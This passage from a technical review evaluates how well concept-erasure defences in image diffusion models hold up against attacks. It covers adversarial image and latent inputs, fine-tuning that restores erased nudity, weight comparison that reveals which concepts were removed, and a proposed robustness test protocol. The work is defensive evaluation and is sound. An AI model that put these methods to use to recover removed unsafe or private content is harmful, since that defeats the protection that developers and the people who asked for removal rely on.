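The attacks allow different numbers of tries, so comparing methods within a column of the table is safer than comparing attacks along a row. The ranking of the defences under IVO is better supported than the size of the gap between text and image attacks.

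A second baseline is the rate at which the same attack succeeds on the unmodified model. For nudity, Xiang and colleagues report that TINA+ succeeded in 42.4% of attempts on the original Stable Diffusion, 44.9% against AdvUnlearn and 47.5% against STEREO. Neither defence lowered the success rate, and all three rates were low because the study defined nudity strictly. Li and colleagues did not attack the original model, so their table lacks this baseline.

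### What the detectors count

NudeNet gives each exposed body part a confidence score, and researchers choose which parts count and how high the score must be. Li and colleagues counted nine kinds of body part, including feet, bellies and armpits, at any score above 0.45, so a clothed person with bare feet can count as nude. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) requires a score of 0.7 and counts only the anus, female breasts and genitalia.

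These choices greatly change the results. On the standard 4,703 inappropriate prompts, Miksa and colleagues counted 743 detections for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a threshold of 0.6. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports 209 for the same model and prompts, using a threshold of 0.75 and six kinds of body part. An unlearning method that left 200 detections would look like a large improvement over 743 but almost useless compared with 209. The threshold and the list of parts may not explain the whole difference, since detections of male parts rose from 49 to 60 despite the stricter threshold. The two groups may have used different versions of the detector or generated different images.

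*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports results at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8. This takes little extra work, because the images don't have to be regenerated, and it shows whether a ranking depends on the threshold.

Changing the detector can affect results as much as changing the threshold. Komaei Koma and colleagues counted the failures of several methods with two nudity detectors, using 4,000 images per method. ESD failed in 510 images according to Open-NSFW2 and 212 according to NudeNet. Adaptive Noise Sampling reduced these counts to 201 and 93. The initial counts differed by more than a factor of two, but the sampling removed somewhat more than half of the failures under either detector. Relative improvements within one test therefore seem more reliable than absolute rates, though the reductions for EAP differed more, at 44% and 30%.

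NudeNet also makes many mistakes. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found it between 74.68% and 78.31% accurate on three collections of images, with both missed nudity and false alarms. If a detector catches a share s of the nude images and wrongly flags a share f of the others, a model that truly produces nudity at rate p will score

s · p + f · (1 − p)

With s = 0.75 and f = 0.25, the detector is 75% accurate. A model that never produced nudity would score 25%, and one that always did would score 75%. Real errors can't be this uniform, because several erased models score close to zero. They probably depend on what the model draws. A method that replaces nudes with lightly clothed people gives the detector more chances for a false alarm than one that produces landscapes.

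*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the threshold to 0.8 to offset such false alarms and adds a vision-language model as a second judge. It also notes that a low flag rate doesn't show that the image still fits the prompt. The two judges may disagree simply because they apply different standards for what counts as explicit.

Style and face classifiers have similar problems. The style classifier used in many of these tests ranks 129 labels. Xiang and colleagues and Zou and colleagues count a success only when Van Gogh ranks first, while Li and colleagues accept any place in the top ten. Ten labels drawn at random would include Van Gogh 7.8% of the time, so AdvUnlearn's 8% for Van Gogh without an attack in the CeFlune tests may be due to chance. For faces, Xiang and colleagues examined all eight images of Taylor Swift that prompt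 attacks had supposedly recovered from VisualErase's model, and found that none resembled her.

### How much could be chance

REFORGE's test on parachutes shows how uncertain a rate from a small sample can be. Zou and colleagues recovered the parachute from AdvUnlearn's model in 26 of 45 attempts. For a success share p in n independent attempts, the standard error is

√(p · (1 − p) / n) = √(0.578 × 0.422 / 45) ≈ 0.074

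A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 43% to 71%.

This is precise enough to show that the attack worked, since the plain prompt succeeded in only two of 45 attempts, but not to rank AdvUnlearn above UCE, from which REFORGE recovered the parachute 32 times. The rise from seven to ten successes on Van Gogh's style could easily be chance. Narrowing the parachute interval to five percentage points either way would take about 375 attempts.

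The CeFlune comparison has that many, and its intervals are about 4.5 points either way for rates near 50%. CeFlune's lead of 16 points over STEREO under IVO is too large to be explained by chance in the selection of prompts. Its lead of 5.2 points under RECALL could be chance, because the interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 11.5 points. Li and colleagues used the same prompts for every method, so comparing the results prompt by prompt could narrow that interval. On the published averages, CeFlune's clearest advantage over STEREO is under IVO, which CeFlune's own developers designed.

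The comparison has other sources of uncertainty that more prompts would not remove. Retraining a method with a different random seed could give a different model, and the tests cover only six concepts. The results also depend on the settings. Halving the weight of CeFlune's preservation loss raised IVO's success rate against it to about the same level as against AdvUnlearn.

### Removal without utility

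SAeUron had a 100% removal rate for all six concepts in the CeFlune tests. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into individual features, and suppresses the features linked to the concept. But after Li and colleagues used it to remove Van Gogh's style, the model also failed to generate apples, cups, sofas, bicycles and dogs when asked. On ordinary captions, the average CLIP score fell from 25.75 to 14.07.

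Li and colleagues left SAeUron out of the attack comparison. Its models could hardly draw anything, so it might well have had the lowest attack success rate. A low rate therefore means little unless the same model, with the same settings, also passes a utility test.

The collapse may not be typical of SAeUron, however. Miksa and colleagues report 18 nudity detections for it and almost normal utility, with an FID of 14.37 and a CLIP score of 30.89, compared with 14.10 and 31.34 for the original model. The two sets of figures can't both describe the same configuration, and the settings in the CeFlune rerun may have suppressed far too much. When a comparison reruns other groups' methods, the results can depend as much on how well the rerun went as on how good the method is.

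SalUn, which retrains the weights most sensitive to the concept, is a milder case. In the VisualErase tests on nudity, none of the six text-based attacks recovered anything from its model, but image quality fell, with FID rising from 14.0 to 31.1. TINA+ still succeeded in 47.5% of attempts.

*EMMA* (2025) benchmarked five methods and found that removed concepts often came back when prompts described them indirectly, and that removal often degraded visually related concepts. According to the paper, unlearning can also amplify gender and ethnic biases, which FID and CLIP would not reveal.

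### Beyond Stable Diffusion 1.4

All the attacks in the CeFlune comparison ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Li and colleagues applied CeFlune to four newer generators but did not attack them. Of the 22 earlier methods they list, five have a published version for FLUX, a newer family of transformer-based generators. AdvUnlearn and STEREO have no published version for any model after the first generation of Stable Diffusion.

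Methods that work on the old model often fail on newer ones. The table shows the nudity detections that remained on the 4,703 prompts as a percentage of each unmodified model's count, calculated from Miksa and colleagues' figures. The ESD figure for Stable Diffusion is for ESD-u.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (%) | FLUX.1-dev (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 17 | 84 |
| UCE | 24 | 29 |
| MACE | 15 | 42 |
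| BARRIER | 2 | 28 |

UCE came closest to keeping its performance, but its CLIP score on FLUX fell from 30.87 to 24.56. BARRIER kept its CLIP score, while its FID rose from 21.32 to 31.11.

Other ports damaged the model more. When Li and colleagues adapted ConceptPrune to Stable Diffusion 3, the removal rate was 97.75%, but the CLIP score dropped from 25.37 to 15.16. *Z-Erase* (2026) explains why some newer designs are fragile. A single-stream transformer processes text and images with the same weights, so training them to forget a word also distorts the picture. *Z-Erase* instead trains only a separate set of parameters. The shared weights might also help extend a defence to image inputs, but that would need testing.

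Tests of robustness on these generators are at an earlier stage. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (October 2025) stated that FLUX still had no systematic benchmark for robustness, and concluded that erased FLUX models remained unsafe under attack. Farashah and colleagues trained text encoders with TEA for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and moved them to FLUX.1-dev without further training. This lowered the attack success rate on three sets of hostile prompts, none of which includes an image.

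The most relevant evidence on image inputs comes from tests of FLUX.1-Kontext, an editor that takes a reference picture and a written instruction. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on it. They first ran 1,039 hostile prompts through FLUX.1-dev, which produced 449 nude pictures, and then gave those pictures to the editor. UVR, which is their own safeguard, and SLD act during generation, while ESD, UCE and EraseAnything change the weights. UVR searches the output for regions that resemble stored examples of the concept, weakens the flow of information into them and adds noise. The table gives the number of unsafe images.

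| Defence | Generated from 1,039 prompts | Edited from 449 nude pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 449 | 402 |
| ESD | 193 | 397 |
| UCE | 239 | 397 |
| EraseAnything | 265 | 400 |
| SLD | 220 | 319 |
| UVR | 97 | 151 |

ESD cut the number of unsafe images generated from prompts by 57%, but cut the number produced by editing pictures by 1%. UCE and EraseAnything show the same pattern. These defences failed on edits even though nobody had altered the input pictures to defeat them. On an easier set of 207 nude pictures, ESD reduced unsafe edits from 175 to 94.

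An image editor is supposed to preserve what its reference image contains, so these tests measure refusal. On the harder set, the three methods that change the weights barely refused at all. UVR did much better, but a third of the edits were still unsafe. The abstract's 77% erase rate for editing comes from the easier set, and the rate on the harder set is 66%.

Models that handle text and images in a single network have received less attention. *EAR* (2025) applies unlearning to one of them, Janus-Pro 7B, and tests whether nudity has been removed with 1,539 prompts that hint at it through metaphor. The tests include no image inputs, so they don't show whether an image could bring the concept back in this kind of model.

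## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

All five attacks in the CeFlune comparison work on erased models in general, and Li and colleagues ran them in the same way against every method. A real attacker could read the paper that describes a defence, work out what the defence relies on and design an attack to exploit that. An adaptive test evaluates the defence against this kind of attacker.

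White-box access alone doesn't make a test adaptive. RECALL uses the gradients of the model under attack, so each altered image is tailored to that model. But the procedure is the same for ESD and CeFlune, and isn't adapted to how either method works. Fixed attacks are useful for comparing defences because every defence faces the same test, but they are weak evidence that a defence will hold once attackers have studied it.

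### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers first met this problem in image classifiers. By 2018, many groups had proposed ways to stop small, deliberate changes to a picture from altering a classifier's answer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine such defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradients that an attacker's search follows. Attacks designed to get around this broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Earlier attacks had failed to find misleading pictures that already existed.

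Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Most of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences by tailoring an attack to each. An adaptive test by a defence's own developers can therefore be too weak, though it is still better than none.

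This history shows that an attack can fail because its search was poor, though it doesn't prove that defences for image generators will fail in the same way. One warning sign from that work is a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so the best white-box result should be at least as strong. In the CeFlune comparison, the white-box attack P4D did worse than the black-box Ring-A-Bell against five of the nine methods, so P4D's low success rates are poor evidence of robustness.

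### What five defences take for granted

The main tests of VisualErase, CeFlune, STEREO, BARRIER and IRECE all used attacks that could be run on any erased model. But each defence depends on an assumption that an adaptive attacker would examine.

VisualErase relies on the denoiser generalising from a limited set of edited pairs to every other latent containing the concept. TINA+ comes closest to testing this, because it uses an empty prompt, which VisualErase trains on, and searches for latents on the finished model. But Xiang and colleagues had already developed TINA+ as a general attack, and they had its results when they compared versions of VisualErase. For nudity, they report six choices of which weights to train, with TINA+ succeeding in 0% to 6.8% of cases, and they selected one with a 0% success rate. This selection can't explain much of the result, since the rate was 0.8% or less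 for four of the other five choices. An attack held back until the settings were final would still have been a cleaner test.

CeFlune selects modules using the concept's name, on the assumption that the same modules matter when the concept is supplied as an image. RECALL and IVO both ran on CeFlune's own weights, but neither attack uses information about which modules CeFlune changed. Li and colleagues designed IVO to expose weaknesses in earlier methods.

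STEREO relies on a few hostile embeddings to stand in for all the others. Srivatsan and colleagues tested this fairly directly by fitting new embeddings to the finished model from pictures they had not used in training. The new embeddings recovered Van Gogh's style in 17.0% of images and tench in 9.78%, compared with 68.0% and 97.2% for the original model. But the test used the same kind of search as the training, so it could easily miss the embeddings that such a search tends to miss. Srivatsan and colleagues also define the attacker as someone who controls the prompt or its embedding. This excludes attacks that supply a latent, such as TINA+, and STEREO did badly against them.

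BARRIER relies on the assumption that nude images produce activity inside the region it measured from 800 generated pictures. Its penalty discourages changes to the layer's response on either side of that region. If a nude image produced activity outside the region, the layer would therefore respond much as it did before unlearning. None of the three text-based attacks in Miksa and colleagues' main test targets this assumption.

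IRECE assumes that the attention maps show where the concept is at the single step when IRECE acts. Weng and colleagues computed their inverted latents without IRECE running, so the attack did not account for it. IRECE also applies a hard threshold and inserts fresh random noise. Athalye and colleagues found that both kinds of operation can make a classifier look robust by disrupting the attacker's gradients. The failure of a standard gradient-based attack against IRECE would therefore not be strong evidence that IRECE works.

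These gaps mean that the published attack success rates describe attackers who had not studied the defence. Any of the five defences might still withstand an attacker who had.

### Scoring by the worst case

An attacker doesn't have to use every attack, only the one that works best. Li and colleagues build this into their definition of attack resistance. For an erased model θ and a set of attacks 𝒜, the score is

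R(θ) = the largest average success rate of any attack in 𝒜

They rank the methods by the mean over the five attacks instead. The table gives both as percentages. RECE repeats UCE's edit on newly found embeddings that bring the concept back.

| Method | Mean | Maximum | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 23.7 | 45.0 | RECALL |
| STEREO | 28.1 | 59.6 | IVO |
| AdvUnlearn | 30.1 | 62.1 | RECALL |
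| RECE | 40.0 | 66.5 | RECALL |
| SalUn | 41.5 | 71.0 | RECALL |
| ConceptPrune | 45.7 | 73.5 | RECALL |
| ESD | 52.7 | 94.2 | IVO |
| AEGIS | 59.1 | 97.3 | IVO |
| UCE | 61.4 | 90.8 | RECALL |

The first six methods rank in the same order by mean and by maximum, so CeFlune's lead doesn't depend on the choice. But the methods look much less safe by the maximum. CeFlune fails in about a quarter of attempts on average, while an attacker who chose RECALL would succeed in almost half. Adding weak attacks also lowers the mean without making the model any safer. A sixth attack that never worked would lower CeFlune's mean from 23.7% to 19.7%.

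SalUn's results for nudity in the VisualErase tests are an extreme case of a mean hiding a successful attack. SalUn gave no protection against TINA+, which succeeded slightly more often against it than against the unmodified model. But the other six attacks failed, so SalUn's mean attack success rate is 6.8%, compared with 37.6% for the unmodified model, which makes it look like a strong defence. For VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues do report the maximum across attacks.

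Even the maximum assumes that the attacker uses the same attack on every prompt. If one attack works on half the prompts and a second works on the other half, the maximum is 50%, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds. A stricter score counts a prompt as broken if any attack succeeds on it. Against CeFlune, RECALL and IVO together broke between 45.0% of prompts (if their successes overlapped as much as possible) and 88.5% (if they never overlapped). Li and colleagues used the same prompts for every attack, so their records should be enough to calculate the exact figure.

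Averaging over concepts can also hide the worst case. With IRECE added to ESD, the white-box rate averaged 44.2% but was 76.7% for automobiles. The highest rates for automobiles with UCE and Receler were 82.0% and 80.7%. The much better results for trucks are little help to a developer who needs to remove automobiles.

Apart from sampling error, the maximum over known attacks is only a lower bound on the true risk, because new attacks can raise it but never lower it. Testing with one attack therefore tends to give a lower maximum than testing with seven, so maxima from different papers are comparable only when the attacks are the same.

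### What a guarantee would have to cover

A mathematical guarantee could in principle settle what testing can't, because it would cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. The standard guarantees for classifiers fit this problem badly, however. They usually start from a given picture x and establish that the classifier's answer stays the same for every picture x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

This suits an attacker who makes small changes to an ordinary picture. But someone attacking an image generator can submit any picture, so there is no original to measure the changes against.

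The same problem arises with latents. A random initial latent in Stable Diffusion has 16,384 independent numbers, and two such latents are typically √(2 × 16,384), or about 181, apart. A guarantee with a radius of 5 around one latent would not cover the next one the program draws, let alone one that an attacker computed from a picture.

A usable guarantee would have to cover every input that the system accepts. Let G be the whole system, x the user's image, c the prompt and ξ the random noise that the system draws for itself. If D is 1 when the output contains the concept, the guarantee could take the form

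P[D(G(x, c, ξ)) = 1] ≤ δ, for every accepted x and c

The probability is over ξ alone, because the attacker chooses everything else. After n attempts, the chance of at least one success is at most nδ. If δ is 0.1%, this bound is 1% after ten attempts, but it reaches 100% after 1,000, which makes the guarantee useless. If the attacker can also choose the initial latent and the sampler is deterministic, no randomness remains, and the guarantee would have to hold for every latent.

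Such a guarantee would also need a definition of the concept that a computer can check, and a separate condition on utility. If D is an automatic detector, the guarantee covers only what the detector recognises.

The bounds for existing methods cover much less. TEA's bound applies only to averages over text prompts, and BARRIER's applies only to what the model should keep.

Another possible standard is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, which Miksa and colleagues describe as the gold standard for unlearning in general. Proving that an erased model behaves almost exactly like the retrained one would strongly guarantee that it had forgotten the concept, but not that it would refuse to produce it, since the dog model could reconstruct churches it had never seen. Retraining also depends on finding all the relevant data, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced some nudity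 after its training data was filtered to remove it.

### Attackers who have the weights

Anyone who downloads an erased model can train it further, which can bring back the removed concept even when no input could. The main result on this comes from George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), as described in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which proposes a defence. They fine-tuned erased models on other concepts, and the removed concept came back with every unlearning method they examined. Some of their training data was close in meaning to the removed concept, which may have made its return easier.

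That result matters even without an attacker. People routinely fine-tune downloaded models to add a character or a style, and could unintentionally bring back a removed concept. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) calls this concept resurgence and describes it as a hidden risk.

The CeFlune paper's test with LoRA adapters showed that a removed concept can be deliberately restored very quickly. AdvUnlearn resisted best, but this may owe a lot to where Li and colleagues attached the adapters. The adapters modified the denoiser's attention layers but not the text encoder, which is the part AdvUnlearn changes. Li and colleagues also think easy restoration could be useful if a developer later wants a concept back.

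How much it matters that attackers can retrain an erased concept depends on whether the original model is also public. A developer who releases only the erased version of a new model could test it by comparing the number of training steps needed to restore the concept with the number needed to teach it to a model that never had it. If restoring the concept takes far fewer steps, the release has made it easier for attackers to obtain.

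The weights can also reveal what the developer removed. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, assume an attacker who has the original weights, the erased model's weights and a list of ordinary words that includes the removed concepts. The attacker doesn't know which unlearning method the developer used or how many concepts were removed. Their tool, TRACER, finds the concepts and their number within seconds, without generating images. Deng and colleagues tested it on image and video generators. On image models, it was more accurate than the alternatives they tried and ran 150 to 137,000 times as fast. Those alternatives included generating images for each candidate word and comparing them.

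UCE's formula shows why this is possible. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives

W − W₀ = (Σ W₀ (c_i\* − c_i) c_iᵀ) A⁻¹

where A is the sum that UCE inverts. Each removed concept adds one term to the difference, and that term contains the concept's own text vector, c_i. An attacker can therefore look for the words whose vectors best account for the change. Methods that use training have no such exact formula, but TRACER also works from the weight changes they leave.

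An attacker who compares the original model's weights with the erased model's could learn which concepts were removed. For nudity this reveals little, because developers usually announce that they have removed it. It is more serious if the removed concepts are people who asked for privacy. The original model may be able to depict thousands of people, and comparing the weights could identify which of them made a request. The attack needs both sets of weights, so it doesn't apply if the developer never released the original or keeps the erased model on a private server.

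TRACER also affects how researchers should test defences. When the original and erased weights are both public, tests should assume that attackers know which concept to look for.

### A minimum test protocol

A claim of robustness against image-based attacks would be much easier to judge if the comparison supporting it met all of the following conditions. Each of the comparisons above meets only some of them.

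1. State the attacker's access and budget before testing. This includes which inputs the attacker controls, whether they have the weights, and how many queries and images they get per attempt. Each attack also needs a baseline in which plain prompts with fresh random noise get the same number of tries.

2. Attack every input that the system accepts. For a research model, this means prompts, learned embeddings, uploaded images at several noise levels and initial latents. Image inputs and latents should be tried with null text, with a harmless word and with the concept's name, because the best choice varies between defences. A hosted service can leave out latents if its interface doesn't accept them. A downloadable model needs a fine-tuning test as well, and its developers should not count any safeguard that a user can switch off.

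3. Include at least one attack aimed at the defence itself. The developers should name the assumption they depend on most, fix all settings, and then have someone try to break that assumption, preferably a group with no stake in the result. The testers should also show that their attack works on a version of the model without the defence. Otherwise a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor.

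4. Report the worst case. This means giving the highest success rate for each concept, the share of prompts that at least one attack broke, and the number of attempts behind each figure. Even no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. The same attacks should also run on the original model, to show how much the defence changed.

5. Control for copying, at least with the unaltered picture alone and with a trained model that never learned the concept, and say whether the test measures refusal or forgetting.

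6. Measure utility on the same weights and with the same settings. Besides FID and CLIP scores, the test should cover look-alike concepts and, for a defence against image inputs, harmless edits of users' own pictures. Those are the edits that such a defence is most likely to spoil.
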